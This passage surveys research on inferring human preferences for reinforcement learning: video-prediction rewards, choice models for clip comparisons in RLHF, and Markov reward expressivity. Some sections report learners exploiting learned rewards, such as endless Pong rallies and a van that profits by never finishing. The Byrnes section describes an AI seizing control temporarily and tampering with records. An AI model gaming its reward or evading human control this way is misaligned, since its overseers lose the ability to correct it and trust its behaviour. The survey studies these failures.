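The clearest gain is over the hand-set preference in MountainCar. The information term made little difference, so the results came mostly from the learned $\log \tilde p$. Behavioural cloning did at least as well on all three tasks without any practice in the environment. The comparison with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is less informative, because the version Shin and colleagues used required dividing continuous states into a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They acknowledge that the tasks are simple and the information term makes training unstable.

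They also suggest that their reward removes the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. It does give a single answer, but only by defining the reward as a log-probability. What the expert sees next depends on both her policy and the transition dynamics:

$$\tilde p(o' \mid o) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, P(o' \mid o, a)$$

In the three test tasks, each action has only one possible outcome. If different actions lead to different observations, an accurate $\tilde p(o' \mid o)$ is the probability of the expert's action, and its logarithm is $\log \pi(a \mid o)$, the empty reward from the previous section. The experiments could not reveal that reward's weakness because the learner practised in the same environment as the expert.

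### Preferences for every step

A comparison by Torresan and colleagues helps explain why a preference about the next observation works better than one about the final goal. Their agents had four moves to get from one corner of a three-by-three grid to the opposite corner, and only 6 of the 256 possible plans succeeded. A *hard* preference put nearly all its probability on one square, while a *soft* one spread it according to distance. Some agents had a single preference for the whole trip, while others had a separate one for each step, which gave them intermediate goals.

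They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. With hard intermediate goals, all ten reached the target in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft intermediate goals took longer and sometimes failed even after the main learning phase. Without intermediate goals, success dropped sharply at around episode 50, and afterwards at least 60 per cent of the agents reached the target in most episodes. Agents with soft preferences did slightly better here than those with hard ones. The agents without intermediate goals explored more, found all six routes and learned more about where each move leads.

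Torresan and colleagues trace some of the failures to the divergence in expected free energy, which can favour plans whose outcome the agent can't predict. Suppose a hard preference gives the target square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar plan that reaches the target on the last of four moves spends three steps on other squares. Each of those steps adds $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the divergence, for a total of about 13.9. If the agent gives every square equal probability at each step of an untried plan, the divergence is about 1.9 per step, or 7.6 in total. The agent therefore scores the untried plan as better than the one that works. If each step has its own goal, the familiar plan's divergence is only about 0.08 per step, and it scores much better than the untried plan.

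The preference that Shin and colleagues learn from demonstrations also provides a target for each step, but the target comes from the expert instead of a designer.

### From observations to video

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to video. They trained a model to predict the next frame of expert recordings, then rewarded a learner with the log-probability the model assigned to each frame the learner produced, plus a bonus for exploration. Without any task reward, the learner came close to expert level on 15 simulated control tasks and performed well on seven Atari games and six robot-arm tasks.

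The bonus is needed because the most probable sequence can be very unlike a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In 1,000 flips we expect about 600 heads, but the most likely sequence is all heads. A learner that only maximises log-probability aims for the equivalent of that sequence. When Escontrela and colleagues removed the bonus in their tests, the learner's behaviour collapsed.

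Other failures came from patterns that were common in the recordings. Robot arms move so little between adjacent frames that the model gave high probability to standing still, and the trained arms hardly moved until the researchers kept only every fourth frame. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's score was always zero in the expert videos. The learner's play became erratic as soon as the opponent scored a point, and was more stable when the researchers covered the scoreboard during the model's training. Escontrela and colleagues also warn that with random environments or noisy demonstrations, this reward can draw a learner to states that are easy to predict. If ten frames are equally likely to come next, the learner's reward is only $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$ even when the forecast is perfect, while looking at a blank wall gives a reward close to zero.

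Researchers still use this kind of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) first translate the learner's frames to look like the expert's, so that a grey simulated robot can learn from videos of an orange one. Their learner beat the alternatives on most of the eleven tasks, eight with a changed colour and three with a changed body shape.

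Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Dream2Reward* that a likelihood mainly evaluates the video model, when a learner needs feedback on its own movement. Their model predicts how the scene should change over the next few frames in a successful run. The reward compares the actual change with this prediction, multiplying a score for direction by a score for size and subtracting a penalty if the size is wrong. The reward is about 1 for moving as predicted, 0.35 for moving the right way but half as far, and about −0.3 for standing still. This removes the incentive to stay still, and *Dream2Reward* reports less exploitation of the reward and better policies, including on real robots. The reward still judges movement against what usually happens in successful demonstrations.

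Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret*, combine a forecast of preferred states with a reward for completing the task. From five demonstrations and the learner's own successes, their model predicts the states a successful run would pass through. The learner then maximises

$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \alpha H$$

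where $r^o$ is the task reward it predicts for its own imagined state, $r^p$ is the task reward it predicts for the preferred state, and $\alpha H$ is a small bonus for uncertainty. The first two terms add up to $2r^o - r^p$, so passing through a frequently demonstrated state earns nothing extra unless the task reward there is high. A separate term encourages the learner to copy the expert's actions.

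On 32 simulated tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried. It succeeded 88 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52 per cent for DreamerV3, a leading world-model method, with behavioural cloning added. The researchers also tested it on two real robot arms. For one, they deliberately recorded poor demonstrations, for example by shaking the arm before it picked up a block. The learner still picked up the block 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 81 per cent for the alternatives. On the other arm, it reached a target position 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the best alternative, a small difference given how much the results varied over four trials. With a reward based only on the expert's observations, the learner would have been rewarded for shaking the arm, as if the expert had wanted that. The task reward used here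 could correct this, but it also meant that the learner didn't have to infer the task.

### Nine mornings in ten

Suppose a town has only one road to its business district, and the road is jammed on nine mornings in ten. Every driver hates the jam, but it is what the driver sees next in nine of ten demonstrations. The learned preference therefore scores a jam at $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$ and a clear road at $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$. These scores reflect the traffic accurately, but they rank a jam above a clear road, which is the reverse of what the drivers prefer.

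The town then opens a bypass that is jammed on two mornings in ten, and a back lane that is always jammed. If jams look the same everywhere, the learner scores the three roads as follows:

| Road | Chance of a jam | Average $\log \tilde p$ | With the information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old road | 0.9 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Bypass | 0.2 | −1.86 | −1.36 |
| Back lane | 1.0 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

With $\log \tilde p$ alone, the learner prefers the back lane, where it is certain to meet a jam. With the full expected free energy, it prefers the old road, where outcomes have the same frequencies as in the demonstrations. It ranks the bypass last in both cases.

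Agents that learn their own preferences from experience make the same error. In one of the tutorial's experiments, agents on the frozen lake started with no preferences and increased their preference for whatever they observed. Some fell into the hole repeatedly and came to prefer it. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built a similar mechanism for larger environments in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. When the environment stayed the same, their agents settled into a small part of the lake. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues note that preferences formed this way can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. The tutorial counts a hole-seeking agent as a success because active inference only requires an agent to behave consistently over time, but the same behavior would be a failure in a learner that is supposed to serve someone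 else's preferences.

The equation for $\tilde p(o' \mid o)$ shows that frequency tracks preference to the extent that the expert controls what she sees. If two observations can follow the same action, the difference between their scores depends on the dynamics as well as on the expert's choices. On the town's only road, it depends only on the dynamics. If each observation follows from a different action with certainty, the difference is $\log \pi(a \mid o) - \log \pi(b \mid o)$, which for a Boltzmann-rational expert is the difference in $Q$-value, not in reward.

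Once the bypass is open, new demonstrations would correct the error, because drivers with the same preferences as before now have a choice. If they take the bypass on 95 per cent of mornings, they meet a jam on only 23.5 per cent, and the clear road scores higher than the jam.

A learner could also compare the drivers with someone who picks a road at random. If there were only one road, both would meet a jam on 90 per cent of mornings, so the comparison would correctly give no evidence about preferences. With the old road and the bypass, the random driver would meet a jam on 55 per cent of mornings and the real drivers on 23.5 per cent, which shows that they avoid jams. But calculating the 55 per cent requires information about the transition dynamics and which roads were available.

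Robot demonstrations often come closer to meeting the condition, because the demonstrator controls most of what happens and researchers discard failures. For their control tasks and Atari games, Escontrela and colleagues kept only the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 recorded episodes, ranked by the task's own reward. Selecting episodes this way already puts information about what is wanted into the data, whereas recordings of everyday traffic also include the mornings when things went badly.

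## What does a choice between two short sequences of behaviour reveal?

Comparisons let a learner ask about a person's wishes more directly than it can by watching what she usually sees. They also work for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as moving a robot whose body is very unlike a human one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train neural networks. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

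1. The learner's policy acts in the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the learner currently estimates.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. An evaluator chooses the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them.
3. The learner adjusts its estimated reward $\hat r$ to fit all the answers so far.

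The third process needs a choice model. Christiano and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule, which for two options can be written as

$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\big(u(h) - u(h')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $u(h)$ is the score of the partial trajectory $h$. The researchers take this score to be the sum of the estimated rewards in the clip. If the rewards add up to 3 in the clip the evaluator chose and 2 in the other, her answer has a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ under the model. Training changes $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The researchers also assume a 10 per cent chance that the evaluator answers at random, to allow for slips.

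With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although the learner never saw the true reward. People's answers were usually only slightly less useful than answers computed from that reward. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When they all came at the beginning, a learner playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

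### Three scores for one clip

The sum of the rewards inside a clip is its *partial return*:

$$u(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

It leaves out everything after the last frame. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing work still assumes that people compare clips in this way.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips that make this hard to believe. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape carries a penalty, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Reversing the sign gives the *cumulative advantage*:

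$$u(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$$

The asterisks mean that the person assumes optimal behaviour from then on. A clip of perfect decisions scores zero, and every mistake lowers the score.

Marklund and Van Roy propose the *bootstrapped return*, which adds to the partial return whatever the person expects after the cut-off:

$$u(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

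This $V$ belongs to the evaluator, and it can be wrong.

Suppose the driver who avoids the bridge compares two five-minute clips of a self-driving car, both starting at her home. In one, the car reaches the entrance to the bridge, where she can't yet see the traffic. It needs another 15 minutes if the bridge is clear and 55 if it is jammed. In the other, the car drives the first five minutes of the long road and has 30 minutes to go. She still cares only about time and expects a jam with probability 0.8, so she thinks the car at the bridge needs another 47 minutes on average.

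| Score | Bridge clip | Long-road clip | Chance she picks the long road ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −5 | −5 | 50% |
| Cumulative advantage | −17 | 0 | 85% |
| Bootstrapped return | −52 | −35 | 85% |

With the correct jam probability of 0.1, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return would both predict that she picks the long road only 25 per cent of the time. The two scores agree because both clips start at home, and the cumulative advantage here is the bootstrapped return minus the value she assigns to being at home, −35.

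Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return can disagree when the clips start in different places. Suppose we replace the bridge clip with one of a car that starts ten minutes from work, drives round the block for five minutes and ends where it began. Its cumulative advantage is −5, which is lower than the long-road clip's. Its bootstrapped return is −15, which is much higher than the long-road clip's −35. Someone grading the driving would choose the long-road clip, while someone asking which car she would rather be in would choose the other.

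The scores can also differ because of luck. If a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning, its partial return and bootstrapped return are high, but its regret still increases because buying the ticket was a mistake.

### What people seem to compare

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten map. A van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move costs a dollar or two, depending on the road surface, and some squares contain coins or roadblocks. Subjects learned these amounts, practised driving the van and then compared the clips in 40 to 50 pairs. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 subjects and 1,812 answers.

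Regret predicted the answers better than partial return. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to giving the subject's actual answer a typical probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. The improvement is modest, and the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

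The choice of model also affected the trained policies. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal deliveries. With roughly 18 to 90, regret did so more often than partial return. Partial return did this well only after the researchers collected extra comparisons that included clips in which the game ended early. Before that, it produced a policy worse than moving at random. If both clips have the same number of moves, adding a dollar to the reward for every move changes neither the difference in partial return nor the predicted answer. The learner therefore can't determine from the answers whether a move costs a dollar or earns one, and a van that earns money by moving can keep earning by not finishing.

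The researchers also fitted a more flexible model to the same answers, with a separate weight for each part of the score:

| | Value at the start | Reward in the clip | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights fitted to the subjects | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The subjects gave the future after the clip almost as much weight as the clip itself, which is strong evidence against partial return. They also made some allowance for where the van started, about halfway between the amounts that bootstrapped return and regret predict. Rewards trained with regret did as well as or better than rewards trained with a version of bootstrapped return that assumes optimal play, at every sample size. But every subject had learned the same rules, and each move had only one possible outcome. The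 study therefore provides little evidence about evaluators with badly mistaken forecasts, or about good decisions that turn out badly.

Christiano and colleagues found that with 1,400 comparisons, their learner did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward gives credit to any behaviour that high reward usually follows. Marklund and Van Roy also take this as a sign that people anticipate later rewards when they choose, but the comparisons came from a program that compared only the true rewards inside each clip, so nobody's expectations could have influenced them. The racing game Enduro is a better example. Human evaluators tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the learner trained on their choices did better than one trained on the game's own score.

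Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to test whether people can change which score they use. When the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, subjects' answers moved towards that score. Training people to calculate a score had the same effect within the same game. In a new game with different rewards, people trained on partial return still shifted towards it, while regret training made no significant difference, perhaps because it tired people out. Even so, in the new game, regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained on it.

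Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but this shift was not significant. Each version had only nine subjects. A further experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could have a bad result. With ten subjects per question, it did not clearly separate judgements of decisions from judgements of outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left for future work the case where bootstrapped return uses the evaluator's own forecast, which may be mistaken.

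An experiment with driving videos gives more direct evidence that forecasts matter. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a simulated car driving well and showed others the car drifting across lanes and crashing. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than the others did.

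The effect was small, and neither group of 46 people differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The clips gave people reason to consider both what the car might do afterwards and how well it could repeat the manoeuvre on screen, so the experiment can't separate these two kinds of forecast.

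Dandekar and colleagues account for this by replacing the optimal policy in the cumulative advantage with the policy the evaluator thinks the learner will follow. *SP3O* uses a similar idea. The evaluator only has to predict how the learner's current policy would continue, which she can learn from the clips, whereas standard regret requires her to know the best possible continuation.

### How a learner can separate a goal from a forecast

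If people's answers depend on their forecasts, a learner has to prevent wrong forecasts from distorting the reward it infers. Comparing clips offers a way to do this that observing actions alone does not, because clips show outcomes as well as decisions.

Suppose we show the driver two finished trips, a clear bridge crossing of 20 minutes and a 35-minute drive on the long road. Both end at work, so whatever she expects to happen next adds the same amount to both scores. If she judges by bootstrapped return, she picks the bridge with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82 per cent. If she liked the long road enough to offset 28 minutes of driving, as the learner in the earlier example inferred, she would pick the long road 79 per cent of the time. Her answers therefore distinguish the two cases, whatever she believes about jams. The learner can then explain her choice between the unfinished clips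 by her low estimate of the bridge entrance's value, without adding a reward for the long road.

Marklund and Van Roy turn this idea into a theorem. They define a *lottery* as a probability distribution over infinite trajectories. Let $\ell \succeq \ell'$ mean that a person's true preference between futures puts $\ell$ at least as high as $\ell'$. Let $h \succeq_\partial h'$ mean that she ranks the partial trajectory $h$ at least as high as $h'$ in her answers. The theorem depends on two axioms.

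*Axiom 1 (reward representation).* Some reward $r$ expresses her preference between futures. This means that $\ell \succeq \ell'$ exactly when

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \right) \ge 0$$

*Axiom 2 (alignment).* There is a policy $\pi$ and a set of transition dynamics $P$ such that

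$$h \succeq_\partial h' \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h')$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h)$ is the lottery that starts with the clip $h$ and continues according to $\pi$ and $P$. She ranks clips by the futures she imagines will follow them. $P$ may differ from the real dynamics, and $\pi$ may be a policy that no one will carry out.

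*Alignment Theorem.* If both axioms hold, then:

1. There is a reward $r$ and a value function $V$ whose bootstrapped returns rank all partial trajectories as she does.
2. For every such pair $(r, V)$, the reward $r$ expresses her true preference $\succeq$.

A learner that finds any reward and value function consistent with the expert's complete ranking can discard the value function and keep the reward, even if her forecasts were wrong.

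To see why her forecast drops out, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the future she imagines. We can subtract $\bar r$ from every reward and let $\tilde V(s)$ be the total of these adjusted rewards that she expects from state $s$ onwards. The worth of a clip together with its imagined continuation is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\big] + \tilde V(s_T)$$

which is a bootstrapped return. Her beliefs affect only $\tilde V$ and the constant $\bar r$. Subtracting the same constant from every step of two infinite trajectories doesn't change which is better, so the adjusted reward expresses the same preference as $r$.

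### What the axioms require

The first axiom requires that a person's concerns can be expressed as a sum of rewards for each step, based only on states and actions the learner can observe. If the driver disliked taking the same road every day, the reward for a single minute on that road could not express this unless the state included her recent trips. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that defining reward on an observed state is a strong assumption, and think it should be possible to relax it.

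The second axiom requires one fixed forecast for every clip, although watching a clip can change what someone expects. If the driver sees several cars cross a clear bridge, she may decide that jams are rarer than she thought. Ending at the bridge entrance is worth more to her after that clip than after another clip that ends there, and no single $V(s_T)$ can represent both values. For future work, Marklund and Van Roy suggest a model in which the evaluator is uncertain about the dynamics and updates her beliefs as she watches.

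The theorem also requires that, in the future she imagines, the starting state has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run. This rules out lasting differences, such as a crash that leaves one passenger injured for life while others recover. With such differences, the imagined average reward would depend on the clip, and subtracting it would no longer be harmless. Chess fails the condition if "won" and "lost" are separate states that last forever, but it can meet the condition if we attach the reward to the final move and let every game end in the same "game over" state.

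Someone who judges only by partial return can break the second axiom, because she gives no weight to what happens after a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy therefore add a fictitious state with zero reward and assume that she imagines it after every clip. The theorem then applies, and the reward it gives is still correct for the original states.

### Two people who disagree about walls

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both want a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Each step in that corner is worth 1, and each step in any other square is worth 0. Both expect the robot to get one step closer with probability 0.9 and otherwise stay put. One knows that walls block the robot, but the other believes that it can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side.

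This changes their answers a great deal. The adjusted value of a square is minus the expected number of steps from it to the goal. For the bottom left corner, this is −8.9 for the person who knows about the walls and −2.2 for the person who believes in wrapping. For the centre square, it is −4.4 for both. If two clips avoid the goal and end on these squares, the first person has a 99 per cent chance of picking the clip that ends in the centre, while the second has a 90 per cent chance of picking the one that ends in the corner.

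The learner used each person's comparisons of random three-step clips separately to fit a reward and a value for every square. It recovered the same reward from both people. After about 15,000 comparisons, the typical error was 0.1 on a scale where the least rewarding square scores 0 and the goal scores 1. The researchers had made the task harder by removing clips that ended in the same square.

In other tests, multiplying the value function of the person who knows about the walls by two, four and eight made learning much slower. Answers that depend mostly on a forecast contain little information about reward. When all the clips ended in the same square, the forecasts cancelled out and learning was faster, especially with the larger value functions.

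The study used simulated people who followed the bootstrapped-return model, so it shows only that the calculation works when its assumptions hold exactly. It also needed a lot of data for a world with 25 squares. Christiano and colleagues' evaluators took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 15,000 comparisons would take someone roughly 13 to 21 hours. Asking about clips that end in the same state should reduce this time, but such pairs may be hard to find in a large environment.

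### When the learner assumes the wrong score

Since nobody knows exactly which score people use, a learner may assume the wrong one. Marklund and Van Roy worked out when each combination of actual and assumed score lets the learner recover a reward that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data of the right kind. For choices based on cumulative advantage, they assume that the learner knows the true dynamics.

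| The person chooses by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can handle choices based on partial return by setting every value to zero, but a learner that assumes partial return can't handle choices based on bootstrapped return. Suppose one action in some state has a reward of 0 and leads to a state the person values at 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state she values at −1. Their scores are 1 and −0.5, so she picks the first 82 per cent of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the data, a learner that assumes partial return concludes that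 the first action has the higher reward. This can happen even if her forecast is correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the bootstrapped-return model to study learners that mistake value for reward in this way.

A learner that assumes choices reflect cumulative advantage can fail even when the evaluator makes no forecast. Marklund and Van Roy describe a good state and a bad one. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives zero, while every action in the bad state gives -1. An evaluator who judges single steps by partial return will tend to prefer leaving the good state. The learner concludes that leaving is the better decision, so it goes to the bad state.

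If people judge by cumulative advantage with correct beliefs, all three learners succeed, at least in the environment they had in mind. Simulations with the delivery game fit this part of the table, as a learner that assumed partial return did better with regret-based answers than a learner that assumed regret did with answers based on partial return.

The row for wrong beliefs is the most worrying, because no learner in the table can recover the right preference. If the driver judges decisions by her own forecast, she expects choosing the bridge to lose her 17 minutes on average, so she will prefer the finished 35-minute trip to the finished 20-minute one because she thinks the driver on the bridge was just lucky. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can fit these answers perfectly with a reward that gives a penalty of 17 for choosing the bridge and no penalty for driving time. It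 will then avoid the bridge even when it knows the bridge is clear.

The protection bootstrapped return offers therefore depends on people judging what happened and what they expect to happen next, without grading the decision. The weights from the delivery game suggest that people also grade the decision to some extent. Asking about immediate outcomes might help, since rewards can be learned from such answers under either partial return or bootstrapped return. However, when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by partial return, their answers fitted that model better than untrained people's answers did, but the rewards learned from them were worse. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguities of partial return, which include the constant that can turn a penalty for each move into a reward.

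## Do people care only about future states?

Marklund and Van Roy's theorem recovers a person's true preference only if a sum of rewards for single steps can express it. Most inverse reinforcement learning makes the same assumption. The assumption can fail because people also care how a result comes about. Separately, a person may judge a state one way in advance and another way on reaching it, which leaves two candidates for what they really want.

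### How a result comes about

Suppose £20 has moved from the driver's wallet to her neighbour's. She may have lent it or repaid a debt, or the neighbour may have stolen it. The money ends up in the same place each time, but she cares a great deal which happened. People also care about promises, consent and who did the work. A parent who wants a child to finish homework usually isn't satisfied if an older brother does it.

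Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, distinguishes preferences about future states from other preferences. Someone with a preference about future states compares courses of action by what the world will be like after they are finished, usually long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back. The customer is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up eating, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. A learner that considers only future states will treat him as irrational even if he enjoys it.

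Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI systems that people can switch off. The goal "humans will wind up in control" ranks future states, and an AI could achieve it by taking power now and handing it back later. The goal "humans will remain in control" rules this out because it also covers the time in between.

One commenter objected that states contain records. If a logbook lists every event, a preference about history becomes a preference about the logbook's final contents. The commenter added that the world is full of records, and nobody could secretly alter them all consistently. Byrnes replied that if an AI can tamper with the logbook, it will, and if the logbook is perfect, it is only a way of building an AI that cares about history. He accepts that the laws of physics are reversible, so any ranking of histories corresponds to some ranking of final states. But for a preference such as telling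 the truth now, that ranking would depend on how individual atoms are arranged, and no one could write it down.

For a learner, the answer depends on what its state records. A navigation system's state may be little more than the car's position on a map, which leaves out nearly everything about how the car got there.

### A round trip that no reward describes

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a language for stating preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. We can then ask which preferences this language can express. The usual kind of reward is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action.

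Suppose the driver likes variety, so she prefers to drive home by a different road from the one she took to work. The state records only where she is. Let $e_B$ and $e_L$ be the total rewards for driving home by the bridge and by the long road. If she took the bridge to work, the long road home must have the higher total reward, so $e_L > e_B$. If she took the long road to work, the bridge must have the higher total reward, so $e_B > e_L$, which contradicts the first inequality.

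A commuter has two roads to work and always comes home by the one she didn't take that morning. If she takes the bridge to work on half of all mornings, she comes home by each road half the time. Equal rewards for the two roads fit those frequencies perfectly, so a learner infers that she has no preference between them. A policy trained on this reward can bring her home by the road she took that morning on half of all days, which she never does herself.

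This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider describing a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type of description, they prove that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, when the state is only a position.

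*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why that task fails. Under a Markov reward, each state has a set of optimal actions, and any policy that chooses only from those sets is optimal. If "always go north" and "always go east" are both optimal, so is a policy that goes north from some squares and east from others. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

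Abel and colleagues studied how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and sets of less similar policies were less likely to have one. Random sets may not resemble what people want, so we can't infer from this how often real preferences have no suitable reward.

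They also show that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for inferring preferences, because even a reward that describes someone's preferences perfectly in one city may be wrong in the next.

### Adding the past to the state

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start with preferences over whole histories, including gambles between histories, and four standard axioms of rational choice:

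- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles, even if she is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: her preferences don't go round in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks one gamble between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle.

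These axioms guarantee that each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$ and that she prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can then always define a reward for each step $t$ as the utility it adds, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. But computing this reward can require remembering everything that has happened so far.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for every step $t$ and all histories $A$ and $B$,

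$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ with $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. The driver's wish for variety breaks the fifth axiom, because the morning's road reverses her ranking of the two roads home.

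The remedy is to record more in the state. If we split "at work" into "at work, came by the bridge" and "at work, came by the long road", a bonus for going home by the other road expresses her preference exactly. *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, gives the example of a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. They note that adding the right history while keeping the state small generally takes considerable cleverness. In their method, a designer writes the condition in a formal logic of past events, and an algorithm works out what history the state must include.

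The condition may not be specified in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes algorithms that learn what to remember, for example when a robot earns a reward for food only if it has washed its hands and kept them clean. A learner that doesn't account for the reward's dependence on the past will behave worse than it could.

A learner needs much more data if preferences can depend on the past. If the driver's preference depended on the order of her last ten trips, each location would split into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. At two trips a day, the learner would need at least 512 days to see her start a trip with each of those histories once.

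*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies how much this slows down reinforcement learning. A *reward machine* is a short list of memory states, such as "coffee requested" and "no request", with rules for moving between them. Suppose there are $Q$ memory states and $O$ ordinary states. If a standard algorithm treats every combination as a separate state, the bound on its total loss over $T$ steps grows in proportion to $QO\sqrt{T}$. Keeping the bound on average loss per step below a fixed level then takes a number of steps proportional to $Q^2$, so ten memory states could take 100 times as many steps as one.

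Bourel and colleagues' algorithm uses the fact that the world works the same way whatever the robot remembers. Its bound grows with $\sqrt{(Q^2E + O^2A)T}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $E$ the largest number of events that matter in any memory state. With 100 ordinary states, four actions and five such events, going from one memory state to ten raises the required number of steps by only about 1 per cent, if the time needed to move between states stays the same. These are worst-case guarantees for a learner that receives the reward and can see the memory state. Someone inferring a preference sees neither the reward nor the memory state. If rewards and transitions can depend on the past in any way, no algorithm can guarantee to learn a good policy from a reasonable amount of data.

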